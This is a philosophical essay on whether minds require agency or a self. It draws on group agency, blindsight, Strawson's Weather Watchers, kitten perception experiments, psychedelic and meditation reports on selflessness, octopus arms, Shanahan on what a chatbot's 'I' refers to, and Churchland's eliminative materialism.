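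List openly assumes that intentional agency does not require consciousness. If it did, free will would require consciousness too, and he does not try to refute the philosophers who think it does. He prefers definitions that assume as little as possible, which seems sensible because it leaves open whether agents must be conscious. Economists and historians also explain many choices without saying what it felt like to make them. But a philosopher like Searle can reply that these explanations refer to beliefs and desires, and that only conscious beings have those.

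List's test for agency differs slightly from Dennett's. For Dennett, being an agent consists in being predictable when treated as one. List thinks the success of explanations that treat a system as an agent is only *evidence* of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He also requires that treating the system as an agent that makes choices explain its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. He says a chess computer lacks free will because a rule that gives the next position for each board position would explain its moves equally well. It is doubtful that such a rule would do so for a strong program, and List says that a system may qualify once it is so complex that other explanations become unworkable in practice.

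### Committees and companies

Unlike zombies, charities, courts and companies are real. List and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents with beliefs and desires of their own. A group's beliefs can't always be whatever most of its members believe, as the following example shows. The three trustees of a charity have agreed to buy a building if, and only if, it is both safe and affordable.

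| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each trustee's own answers are consistent. If the charity follows its majority views about safety and cost, it will buy a building that two of the three trustees think it should not buy. If it follows the majority against buying, it must give up its view on one of the other questions. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members and all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views.

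A group that wants to act consistently must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. It can keep records, notice conflicts between its decisions and correct them. List and Pettit think that a group organised this way meets the conditions for intentional agency. List reports that the philosopher Kendy Hess argues that companies act on reasons and motives of their own, in answer to the objection that they are puppets of the people who control them.

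Few people think a charity has experiences beyond those of its individual trustees. List argued tentatively in 2018 that groups lack consciousness, drawing on a theory that links consciousness to how closely a system integrates information. If List is right, the charity is an agent with no experiences of its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, however, has argued that materialists should take seriously the possibility that the United States is conscious, because it processes information in many of the ways that supposedly make brains conscious.

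But every view the charity holds has passed through the minds of conscious people. Someone who thinks all thought depends on experience can therefore say that the charity's beliefs get their content from the trustees, as the words in its minutes do. On this view, an agent need not feel anything itself, but there could be no agents in a world where nobody felt anything. Groups of people cannot disprove this, because their members are conscious.

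### Acting on what one cannot see

Some people with brain damage can respond to things they say they do not see, a condition called "blindsight". In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a patient known as TN in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*. Two successive strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. Brain scans showed that he had no working visual cortex left, and clinical tests showed that he was blind across his whole visual field. The researchers placed barriers along a corridor and filmed him walking down it. They reported that he reached the end, skilfully avoiding the barriers.

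TN was a single case, but controlled experiments with other patients have given similar results. Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) tested GY, a man who had been blind in half of his visual field since a childhood accident. He had to make a simple judgement about a target in the blind half and then bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers, so he won less than he could have if he had known when he was right.

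Ian Phillips, a British philosopher, argued in 2021 that blindsight is really degraded conscious vision. On his view, the patients have faint and peculiar visual experiences and are reluctant to call them seeing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect things from how willing they are to report them, shows how this could happen. Suppose that a patient's visual system produces a signal of varying strength. The average is 0 when there is no target and 1 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The patient is cautious, and reports seeing something only when the signal is stronger than 2.5. In another test, he gets two glimpses, only one of which contains the target, and he must choose between them. He picks the one with the stronger signal. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, then:

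Probability that he reports a target that is there = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 7%

Probability that he chooses the right glimpse = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76%

A single weak signal explains why the patient almost always denies seeing the target yet guesses well. GY's bets may have a similar explanation, because a cautious person will bet low on a faint impression even if it is usually correct. In a 2008 study by Morten Overgaard and colleagues, another patient rated the clarity of each experience on a four-step scale instead of just saying whether there had been one. The patient's answers were more accurate when the ratings were higher, which suggests that some faint experiences had gone unreported when the only choices were yes and no.

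But the calculation does not show that the weak signal is conscious. Signal detection theory relates signal strength to people's answers, and a signal could affect a guess without being felt. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips along these lines. TN's walk does not settle the dispute either, because impressions too faint for him to call seeing might have guided his steps.

Even if TN had no visual experience at all, he would not be an example of an unconscious agent. He was awake, he could hear the people around him, and he was presumably consciously trying to get to the end of the corridor. A person standing up can lift either foot off the ground, but it does not follow that she can lift both and remain standing. Similarly, each of a person's abilities might work without consciousness even if they could not all do so at once. Steward can say that TN's steps were the actions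 of a conscious animal that did not see where it was going. Sleepwalkers come closer to unconscious agency, but some of them remember dreamlike experiences afterwards.

Blindsight provides some evidence that experience matters to action. Patients usually have to be asked to guess, and a thirsty patient would probably not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of her visual field. She may need conscious vision to use what she sees for whatever she happens to want. But the American philosopher Ned Block has imagined a patient with "superblindsight", who learns to prompt himself to guess. He knows that there is a glass to his left, just as a fact may suddenly come to mind, but he has no visual experience of it. Nobody has found such a patient. If the description makes sense, though, humans need conscious vision because of how their brains distribute information, and other agents could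 distribute it differently.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's *Mental Reality* also contains the best-known example of experience without action. The Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. They may hope all morning that the clouds will clear. But they have no bodily means of acting and are not even disposed to act. An outside observer could never detect their mental lives.

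Human paralysis is a less extreme case. In an experiment published in 1947, the American anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues inject him with curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles. They gave him two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing, and kept him alive by artificial ventilation. He later reported that he had been conscious throughout. But Smith was still an agent, though he could not move his muscles. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysed people still have dispositions to act, and that paralysis is frustrating partly because they cannot act on them. The Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act.

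Many philosophers would deny that the Weather Watchers hope for anything. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanting tea is simply being disposed to get some. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker use a theory of this kind against Strawson, according to Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). They hold that you can want something only if there is at least one kind of action you don't regard as useless for bringing it about. The Weather Watchers can do nothing about the clouds, so on their view the Weather Watchers cannot want them to clear.

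A functionalist who wants to allow that the Weather Watchers have minds might say that they *are* disposed to act, because they would chase the clouds away if they had suitable bodies and powers. Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. If they could, Milligan argues, a heap of the chemicals that make up his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, just as he is, because it would applaud if someone first arranged it into a person like him.

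Milligan also argues that we often want things we can do nothing about. A bereaved man wants his wife back. A woman may want a distant planet to contain water only because she wants her friend's paper about its chemistry to be right. These are real desires, and they seem to refute Döring and Eker's requirement. But the woman is already an agent, and if she came to believe that she could help put water on the planet, she might well try. Milligan thinks that appealing to what she would do if her beliefs changed stretches the idea of a disposition too far. Even if it does, her case still differs from that of creatures who have never been able to try anything.

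Atheist Ethicist takes a middle position, comparing a desire to a magnetic field that still exists when no compass is around to detect it. On this view, the Weather Watchers could have desires, but we would never have a reason to attribute any to them. That seems right about the evidence, but it isn't an objection to Strawson, who claims only that such creatures are possible.

### What is left of wanting?

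Strawson connects wanting with pleasure and displeasure instead of a disposition to act. The Weather Watchers' desire for sunshine consists partly in the fact that they would be pleased if the sun came out. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson's case against the action-based theory but thinks Strawson makes a similar mistake. According to Roughley, Strawson warns us not to assume that other minds must be like ours, then assumes that they cannot want things without feeling pleasure. Roughley points out that we often want things we do not expect to enjoy. One of his characters, Jock, wants a cold shower because he thinks it is good for his health, and may never come to like it.

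Roughley therefore invents the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too. They still set standards for the weather by thinking, in effect, "let it rain", and they note whether it does. For Roughley this is the core of wanting, and the urge to act and the pleasure of success are only its usual effects. He thinks belief is the one capacity they could not lose, because nobody can want something to be the case without some idea of what it is for things to be the case.

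It is unclear whether these creatures still want anything. Suppose one of them thinks "let it rain", and another merely imagines rain and notes whether it comes. Neither is moved to act, and neither will be glad or sorry about the result. Roughley would say that only the first has set a standard, but it is hard to say what setting a standard consists of once we have removed everything it normally leads to. This problem does not arise for Strawson's original creatures, because they are disappointed when it doesn't rain.

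The Weather Watchers might still feel the warmth of the sun even if a functionalist could show that they want nothing. An argument in McGinn's *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism* (2023) would support this possibility. Pain usually leads to later mental events, such as the belief that one is in pain, the wish to escape it and a memory of it. Suppose that a catastrophe in the brain prevented a pain from having any of its mental effects. McGinn argues that the victim would still have been in pain, so those effects cannot be necessary for pain.

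Functionalists can answer this with David Lewis's 1980 argument that a state can be pain in someone in whom it has none of the usual effects, provided that it has them in most members of that person's population. On this view, McGinn's victim is in pain because the same state makes other people wince and cry out. This answer does not help with the Weather Watchers, since none of them has ever winced. But their sensations do have mental effects, as when warmth leads a Weather Watcher to believe that the sun is out and to remember last summer. A functionalist who defines sensations by their place among other mental states can therefore accept that the Weather Watchers have experiences. Only versions of functionalism that also require a link to behaviour rule this out.

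### Do the Weather Watchers do anything?

Strawson uses "action" to mean public behaviour. Milligan notes that this leaves out things like mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher who works out the average rainfall for the month, or tries to remember when it last snowed, seems to be doing something on purpose. If so, the Weather Watchers have intentional agency, though they exercise it only in thought.

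Strawson argued in a 2003 essay that there is much less action in thinking than we suppose. Someone who is asked for the product of 7 and 12 can turn her mind to the question, but the answer just comes to her. Thinking often works this way, but turning one's mind to a question, or returning to it after a distraction, still looks like an action. To get experience without any intentional agency, we would have to simplify Strawson's Weather Watchers further and imagine a creature that feels warmth when the sun comes out and cold when it goes in, but never directs its attention to anything. This description seems to contain no contradiction, though such a creature would have much less of a mind than the Weather Watchers.

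Strawson's Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and feel things but cannot behave, might still have minimal agency. A rooted living thing has to take in water and repair itself, and it may regulate these exchanges as a tree does. Strawson does not say how the Weather Watchers stay alive. Enactive theorists could therefore accept that the creatures feel something but deny that they lack agency entirely. This reply would be harder to make if the Weather Watchers were made of something like rock and needed no maintenance. Enactive theorists would then have to argue that nothing of the kind could feel anything, and it is hard to see how they could do so just by analysing what experience is.

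### Does seeing depend on moving?

Some enactive theorists have a more specific objection about perception. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing depends on practical knowledge of how things would look if one moved. For example, a jug looks solid to us because we know, without thinking, that a step to the left would bring more of its handle into view. Creatures that have never moved would seem to lack this knowledge. If so, the Weather Watchers could not see a cloud as a distant object, and Strawson was not justified in saying that they understand space.

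Supporters of this view often cite an experiment on ten pairs of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Eight pairs lived in darkness until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had seen some light earlier, while unable to walk about. Then, for three hours a day, the active kitten walked in circles inside a drum with striped walls, while the passive kitten rode in a small gondola connected to it by bars. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the active kitten could change its view by walking.

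After an average of about 30 hours of this, the active kittens in the main group stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, but the passive kittens did not. Held and Hein also tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose either side about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the passive kittens passed the same tests.

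In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passive kittens had just been bored or sleepy in their gondolas. They gave individual kittens both kinds of experience, with one eye open while they walked and the other while they rode. The kittens could guide their paws only with the eye that had been open during walking. But in 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side of the cliff without walking in the light, if they had interesting moving things to watch, such as toy cars. So kittens may need active movement to learn to guide their paws, while attention may be enough for them to learn to avoid a drop.

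All of these tests measured what the kittens did. A passive kitten may have seen the drop clearly without having learned to connect what it saw with where to put its feet. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has made this sort of objection to Noë's use of the experiment. Held and Hein found that the passive kittens' pupils responded normally to light and that their eyes followed moving objects. These kittens could see, and they also had agency, since they could walk about when they were not in the apparatus.

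The experiment is therefore evidence about how cats acquire certain visual skills, and much weaker evidence about what any perceiver must be like. A kitten could have been born with the skills that Held and Hein's kittens had to learn, as many animals are born able to walk. The Weather Watchers could also learn about space by watching things that move on their own. If a cloud passes behind a hill and comes out on the other side, they have some evidence that it is further away than the hill. Noë could reply that this would not give them the practical knowledge that seeing requires, but he would need to support that claim with something other than the kitten experiment.

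A more serious difficulty for the Weather Watchers is that they are unlikely to evolve. Natural selection can favour good eyesight only if it affects survival or reproduction, and nothing a Weather Watcher sees affects what it does. We should therefore not expect to find such creatures on another planet. This does not show that they are impossible, though, and an engineer with enough time might be able to build one.

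### Prediction without goals

Some computer scientists would like to build something similar, though they are interested in its knowledge rather than its feelings. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without having goals or preferences about what happens. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could ask it how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, for example, and use the answer to decide whether to let another AI system take that action.

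The Scientist AI proposal assumes that a system can represent how things are without wanting them to be different. Roughley thinks this is arguably possible, since wanting depends on believing but believing may not depend on wanting. Philosophers who think that beliefs by nature guide action will say that a Scientist AI would have no beliefs, only outputs that people could use to form their own. The proposal also faces a practical problem, because a system may need to decide which calculations are worth doing to answer a hard question well, and deciding what to do in order to get a good answer already looks like pursuing a goal.

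## Can there be experience without a self?

René Descartes thought he could doubt almost anything except that he was thinking, and therefore that he existed. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, replied that Descartes assumed too much even in saying "I think". He suggested that we should say "it thinks", as German speakers say "it flashes" when there is lightning, without supposing that something behind the lightning does the flashing.

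Lichtenberg's remark could mean that there are experiences nobody has. Few philosophers accept that, because a toothache has to be some person's or animal's toothache. But someone might have an experience without being aware of herself in any way. A cat asleep in the sun may feel warm without any sense that the warmth is its own. Debates about the minimal self are mostly about whether this is possible.

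### The minimal self

The philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks there cannot be experience without a self. Suppose you and a friend both have headaches. You know about hers because she tells you and rubs her forehead, but you feel your own. Zahavi takes this to be a difference in how the two headaches appear to you, and calls the way your own appears "for-me-ness". Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, identify the minimal self with this first-personal character of experience. They deny that it is an extra sensation alongside the throbbing.

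A minimal self is much less than most people mean by a self. A man whose legs are numb after an anaesthetic has an incomplete sense of his body. A woman with severe amnesia may have no life story to tell, and a newborn has no concept of itself. On Zahavi's account, each of them has a minimal self if they feel pain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, anyone who denies for-me-ness seems to face two bad options. Either my own mind does not appear to me at all, or it appears to me just as other people's minds do. The philosopher Chris Letheby suggests a way to avoid both. I have a special way of knowing about my headache because I am the one who has it, but it does not follow that the headache appears in a special way.

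Day and Zahavi reply that Letheby is attacking a stronger claim than theirs, that experiences feel as if they are *mine*. They use "for-me-ness" to mean only a person's awareness of an experience while living through it. They quote Frankfurt, who argued that an experience would be unconscious if the person having it were not aware that it was occurring. On this view, consciousness is like a lamp that lights up itself as well as the room.

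Even if Frankfurt is right, he has shown only that consciousness includes awareness of an experience, not of a self. Matthew MacKenzie, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, accepts that consciousness is aware of itself but thinks a self also requires ownership, agency and valuing things. Day and Zahavi think a first-person perspective is enough, and they admit that much of this dispute is about how little we are willing to call a self.

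This admission makes Zahavi's view less useful for defending the bounded view. If having a minimal self just means that an experience appears to whoever has it, then every conscious mind has one, but saying so adds hardly anything to saying that the mind is conscious. It would be more informative to claim that every conscious mind has some sense of its body, its location or its control over its thoughts, but unusual human experiences could refute any of these claims.

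### How a brain could model a self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that the sense of being a self comes from a model in the brain.

1. The brain builds a model of the world, which it uses to predict events and guide behaviour.
2. The organism is part of that world, so the brain also models the organism, including its posture, hunger, feelings and plans.
3. Some of this self-model is conscious.
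4. The brain does not represent the self-model *as a model*. The organism cannot observe the processes that produce it, so it looks through the model as we look through a clean window.
5. The organism therefore takes what the model represents to be simply there. A woman who comes in from the snow does not feel that her brain is representing a cold person. She feels that she is cold.
6. The self-model also represents the organism as related to other things, for instance as looking at a fire, and this gives it a point of view.

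Metzinger concludes that nobody has ever had a self or been one. There are only organisms whose brains produce the appearance of a self.

In a 2007 experiment, Bigna Lenggenhager, Metzinger and colleagues showed how easily part of the self-model can go wrong. Participants wore goggles that showed them their own backs, filmed from two metres behind. An experimenter stroked each participant's back, so the participant felt the strokes while seeing them on the body in front. Many felt as if the body they saw was their own. The experimenters then blindfolded the participants, moved them, and asked them to return to where they had been standing. They tended to go too far forward, towards where they had seen the body.

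The experiment supports the claim that the brain works out where we are and can get it wrong. Such a mistake does not show that there is no self. But Metzinger's theory suggests how experience could occur without a sense of self. If that sense comes from a model, the brain might be able to stay conscious when the model is no longer active.

### What meditators report

Some meditators describe a state of "pure awareness", in which they are aware of being aware and perhaps of nothing else. Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online in five languages for *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*. Those who had been in this state picked one occasion and answered 92 questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions included "Did you have thoughts?" and "Was there a sense of self?" Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The median age of these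 respondents was 52, and 77% meditated regularly.

Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They settled on 12 groups, which accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers. One group included questions about emptiness, about losing the boundary between oneself and one's surroundings, and about a "pure knowing" that knew itself "while you had nothing to do with it". People who gave high ratings to these descriptions tended to report a weaker sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger take this as evidence of a kind of self-awareness without awareness of a self.

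But a tendency for one rating to fall as others rise does not show that anyone's sense of self disappeared. The answers were also rather unreliable. The questionnaire asked about a non-visual "radiance" twice, in slightly different words, and only about half of the respondents gave two ratings within 10 points of each other. Many respondents had probably also read or heard that meditation dissolves the self, a problem Gamma and Metzinger call "theory contamination".

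Even if the descriptions are accurate, they don't clearly count against Zahavi's view. An awareness that knows itself, without thoughts or a sense of being a person, is close to what he means by a minimal self.

### Kinds of selflessness

People who say that they lost their "self" may mean different things. Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, distinguishes six kinds of self-consciousness: thinking of oneself as oneself, awareness of one's own location, the sense that one's body is one's own, the sense of controlling its movements, the sense that one's thoughts are one's own, and the sense of controlling them. A state is partially selfless if it lacks at least one of these and totally selfless if it lacks every kind of self-consciousness.

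People often lose part of their sense of self. A student absorbed in an equation is not thinking about herself, though she may still feel the chair against her back. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) suggests that meditation and psychedelic drugs can affect a person's sense of their life story and of their body in different ways.

Millière's best evidence for total selflessness comes from 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic found in the toxin of a species of toad. When snorted, it lasts only 10 to 20 minutes. In a survey of 515 users that Millière cites, 95% reported losing their usual sense of space. Other users say that they could not think, could not feel their bodies and had no control over what was happening. The journalist Michael Pollan wrote that he wondered whether he was dying, although "there was no longer a thinker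 to have" the thought, a description very close to Lichtenberg's "it thinks".

Millière quoted 19 reports of 5-MeO-DMT experiences. Day and Zahavi analysed 411, nearly all of them from Erowid, a website where people anonymously describe their drug experiences. They found that 223 (54%) described some disruption or loss of self-consciousness. The first four rows of the table cover Millière's six kinds, and a report could count towards more than one row.

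| Change in self-consciousness | Example | Share of 411 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking of oneself as oneself | Losing all sense of one's identity | 5.6% |
| Not owning or controlling one's thoughts | Racing thoughts that seem not to be one's own | 2.2% |
| Not knowing where or when one is | Feeling outside time | 15.6% |
| Not owning or controlling one's body | Seeming to be made entirely of thought | 9.5% |
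| Loss of nearly everything | Feeling that there is nothing to oneself | 16.8% |

Another 12.9% of the reports described a stronger or expanded sense of self. One person felt as if they were swimming in an ocean of themselves.

The 69 reports in the last row matter most for this debate. Day and Zahavi think that the people who wrote them still had a minimal self but could no longer tell *who* they were, like someone who wakes in a dark room with total amnesia. They point out that Pollan elsewhere describes the "ego" as an "inner neurotic" that tries to run his mental life, which he could lose without losing for-me-ness. They also argue that his terror must have mattered to someone.

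The point about Pollan's use of "ego" is a good reason not to take such reports literally. The point about terror is weaker. Terror requires someone who is terrified, but a mouse in a cat's jaws can presumably be terrified without being aware of itself as the one in danger.

Day and Zahavi's use of the reports has a more general problem. They hold that consciousness includes for-me-ness by its nature, and that looking for exceptions is therefore misguided. If so, none of the 411 reports could have counted against their view, and it is hard to see how the reports could count in favour of it. We can still use the reports to find out what else people lose.

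There is now a good deal of agreement on that question. Day and Zahavi accept that all six of Millière's kinds of self-consciousness can disappear under the drug. According to them, Millière accepted in a 2025 article that every conscious state has for-me-ness, but he prefers not to call it self-consciousness. His remaining disagreement with them is largely about words. Letheby disagrees with them about the experiences themselves, since he thinks that some drug experiences lack for-me-ness too.

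### Who remembers a selfless experience?

Metzinger himself raised an objection to reports of selfless states. If I remember an experience as something I went through, it seems I must have been there, and aware of myself, when it happened. In *Selfless Memories*, Millière and Newen (2022) set out the argument roughly as follows.

1. People who report selfless experiences describe them as experiences that they had, and as lacking any self-consciousness.
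2. A person can accurately remember an experience as her own only if she was self-conscious when she had it.
3. So nobody can accurately remember a selfless experience as her own.
4. So these reports are at least partly wrong.

Millière and Newen reject the second step because of how memory works. Many psychologists now think that we partly reconstruct past events when we remember them. The brain stores the gist of an event and fills in the rest later from general knowledge. A man who remembers a childhood birthday may recall only a cake and some candles, and supply the kitchen from what he knows about the house. Similarly, a meditator's brain might store an experience with no trace of a self in it, and add "this happened to me" only when she remembers it. The addition would be true, because it did happen to her.

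A patient known as R.B. provides some support for this reply. After a head injury, he could remember scenes from his past in detail and knew that he had been there, but they felt as if they had happened to someone else. So the feeling that a memory is one's own can be missing even when the memory is accurate. Millière and Newen infer that this feeling usually arises when we remember an event, rather than simply being preserved from it.

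They also explain why these reports can sound contradictory. If Mary says, "When I was meditating, I did not exist," she cannot mean this literally, since she was meditating. She probably means that her *sense* of herself was gone. Similarly, a meditator who says that there was no time probably means that her sense of time was gone, not that time stopped.

This is a good answer to the claim that accurate reports of selfless experience are impossible, but it does not show that the reports we have are accurate. If memory can add a self that was not part of the experience, it can also leave out one that was. Someone who has taken a drug that disrupts thinking may remember little of what happened and later mistake a gap in her memory for a gap in her experience.

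### Dark phenomenology

A person may know little about an experience even while having it. Roden calls a feature of experience "dark" if having it gives us little or no understanding of it. For example, you can tell two very similar shades of blue apart when the paint cards are side by side, but if you see one of them again the next day, you may not know which it is. Your experience had finer detail than you could remember or describe.

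Roden's main example is the flow of time. When we listen to a tune, each note seems to run into the next. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view), thought that every moment of experience includes a sense of what has just passed and what is about to come. Phenomenologists have argued that we can grasp this structure by reflection, and that any being must have it to experience a world of objects.

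Roden objects that time may seem to flow continuously even if our experience of it is not continuous. To find out, we would have to examine our experience over smaller and smaller intervals, and our attention and memory are not good enough for that. A film looks continuous although it consists of separate pictures, and nobody could discover this just by watching more carefully. Our experience might also come in steps too short for us to notice. If we cannot tell how our own experience of time is structured, we cannot use it to work out what every possible subject must be like.

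The same objection applies to claims about the self. If someone reflects on many of her experiences and finds a sense of self in all of them, reflection may have introduced that sense, or she may have misunderstood what she found. She has also examined only human experiences, and only those she could reflect on.

Zahavi could reply that for-me-ness is just the fact that an experience appears to someone, so it is not a hidden detail like the fine structure of time. That may be right, but if for-me-ness includes anything more, such as a contrast between oneself and the world, Roden's objection applies.

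Someone who noticed no self during a drug experience may have missed a very faint one, just as a diver in muddy water may miss fish that are there. This doubt is serious for claims of *total* selflessness. It is less serious when someone says that she could not feel her body, because people are usually fairly good at noticing whether they can feel their legs.

Roden's argument weakens the claim that every possible experience includes a self more than it weakens reports of experience without one. Such a report concerns a single occasion, and the person may be right about it even if she observed it badly. No amount of introspection could establish a claim about every possible experience, but Roden's argument does not show that the claim is false.

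### Eight arms

Philosophers who ask whether an experience must be *for someone* usually assume that each body has at most one subject of experience. This is less obvious for the octopus, which has about 500 million nerve cells, most of them in its arms. Each arm can control many of its own movements, and a severed arm will still pull away from something harmful.

The arms can even avoid one another without help from the brain. In 2014, Nir Nesher and colleagues found that the suckers on a severed arm would grab most things, including a skinned octopus arm, but not octopus skin. Something in the skin apparently stops the suckers from attaching. This keeps an octopus's arms from getting tangled without the octopus needing a detailed map of where they all are.

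The arms are not fully independent, however. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a maze they could enter with only one arm. The correct path led briefly out of the water, so the arm could not follow a chemical trail to the food. The octopus could see which compartment held the food, and most learned to guide the arm to it. The eyes send signals to the central brain, so the brain must have influenced where the arm went.

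Nobody knows whether an octopus's arm feels anything. If it does, the pain of a pinched arm might belong to the whole octopus, to the arm alone, or partly to both. Zahavi's account allows any of these answers because it requires only that each experience appear to some subject, so the octopus is not an example of experience without a minimal self. But it suggests that an animal could have experiences without a single point of view, and that a body can distinguish itself from other things, as the suckers do, without any sense of self.

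### What a language model's "I" refers to

An octopus at least has a body, which helps us decide what we are asking about. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, the computer scientist and philosopher Murray Shanahan (2025) considers something stranger, a chatbot of the kind common in early 2024, with no body, no tools and no memory from one conversation to the next. He asks how we could describe its experience of time and its self if we came to think of it as conscious, though he does not claim that it is.

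Because the system calculates each piece of text separately, an engineer could stop it halfway through a sentence and restart it a year later without changing the rest of the sentence. A child catching a ball can't be paused like this, because the ball would keep moving. But each of the system's calculations depends on the conversation so far and helps to predict what comes next, so Shanahan warns against inferring from such pauses that the system's experience, if it had any, would consist of isolated flashes.

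He thinks a different contrast with animals is more important. What an animal sees usually changes only a little from one moment to the next, whereas each piece of text may be nothing like the piece before it. If human experience is like a string of white pearls, the system's would be like a string of beads in random colours. Roden's argument applies here too. We can't tell by reflection whether our own experience is made of separate pieces, so we should not assume that a system built from separate steps is too different from us to have experiences.

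It is also hard to say what the system refers to when it uses the word "I". Shanahan considers several candidates:

- the trained model, which is an abstract mathematical object;
- the program running in a data centre, which may serve many people at once;
- the part of that program that is serving one user;
- the model together with the record of one conversation.

What "I" could refer to depends on the sentence. If the system says, "I am still learning," then "I" can't mean the current conversation, because any retraining will happen later. But if it says, "When I told you I was happy, I was speaking figuratively," then "I" must mean the current conversation, since the system has no access to any others. A conversation would also be a peculiar self, because the user can copy it, edit it, or go back to an earlier point and continue in a different direction.

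Shanahan concludes that nothing in the system could be a lasting self. He also argues that there is no hidden fact about whether it is conscious, because we can't say who or what the conscious subject would be. He thinks the most we can hope for is an agreed way of talking about such systems.

The first conclusion seems right for the systems he describes. Many newer systems can remember earlier conversations, which gives them somewhat more continuity, though people can still copy and edit those memories. But a minimal self does not have to last. On Zahavi's account, a flash of discomfort felt for a tenth of a second would be enough.

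The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Even if we couldn't say whether a pain belonged to an octopus or to one of its arms, there could still be a fact about whether anything hurt. Shanahan, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, would reply that such hidden facts are an illusion created by our language. But that is a general view about consciousness, and the difficulty of finding a self in a chatbot does little to support it.

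Asking the system would not help much either. Shanahan reports that language models readily turn to Buddhism when users encourage them to discuss their own selfhood, and he does not take what they say as evidence of an inner life. These models have learned from a great deal of human writing about losing the self, so theory contamination is a much worse problem for them than for meditators. When a meditator says her sense of self disappeared, we can at least be confident she had an experience to describe.

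## If there are no selves or agents, do the conditions fall away?

Metzinger concludes that nobody has ever had a self. If he is right, and people still have minds, then a mind doesn't need a self. Similarly, if nobody has ever believed anything, and people still have minds, then a mind doesn't need beliefs. But eliminativism doesn't defeat the bounded view by itself, because a philosopher who is certain that every mind has a self could accept Metzinger's conclusion and infer that there are no minds.

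### Churchland's case against belief

*Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland 1981) argues that folk psychology is a theory, and probably a false one. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace it one day.

He calls it a theory because it relies on rough laws. When we say that a man ran because he wanted to catch the 8:15 and believed it was about to leave, we assume that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. Churchland sets laws of this kind beside those of physics:

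- If a body has mass m and a net force f acts on it, it accelerates at f/m.
- If a person believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, the person believes that q.

The first law uses relations between numbers, and the second uses relations between statements. Churchland thinks this removes the mystery about how beliefs can be about things. We use statements to describe people, just as we use numbers to describe bodies.

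If folk psychology is a theory, looking inward cannot guarantee that it is true. People once looked up and felt certain that the sky turned around them. Someone who looks inward and feels certain that she has beliefs may likewise be using a bad theory to describe what she finds.

Churchland thinks folk psychology is a bad theory because it explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what mental illness is, how memory works or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Its scope has also shrunk. People once explained storms by the anger of the sea, but now they apply folk psychology only to people and some animals, and they explain people little better than Sophocles did. Chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience also fit together, but beliefs and desires have no obvious place among them.

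Folk psychology can be incomplete without being false, just as a railway timetable can be right about when trains leave without explaining how engines work. Fodor pointed out that a stranger can telephone from Arizona, invite him to lecture, and rely on him to get off a plane there days later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the usual reply, that people overlook the failures of a theory they are attached to. That may explain why we overrate folk psychology, but it doesn't explain why predictions like the stranger's succeed.

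Many philosophers thought that neuroscience could not show that beliefs don't exist, because they took a belief to be any state with the right causes and effects. Churchland answers with a story about alchemists, who held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shine and melt. When modern chemistry arrives, a clever alchemist says that having this spirit just *means* being disposed to shine and melt. Metals do have those dispositions, so he concludes that alchemy is safe. Churchland argues that almost any bad theory could be rescued this way. But the alchemist succeeds only by giving up the claim that a spirit explains the shine. A defender of belief can still claim that beliefs explain actions, provided that something in the running man represents the train and helps to make him run.

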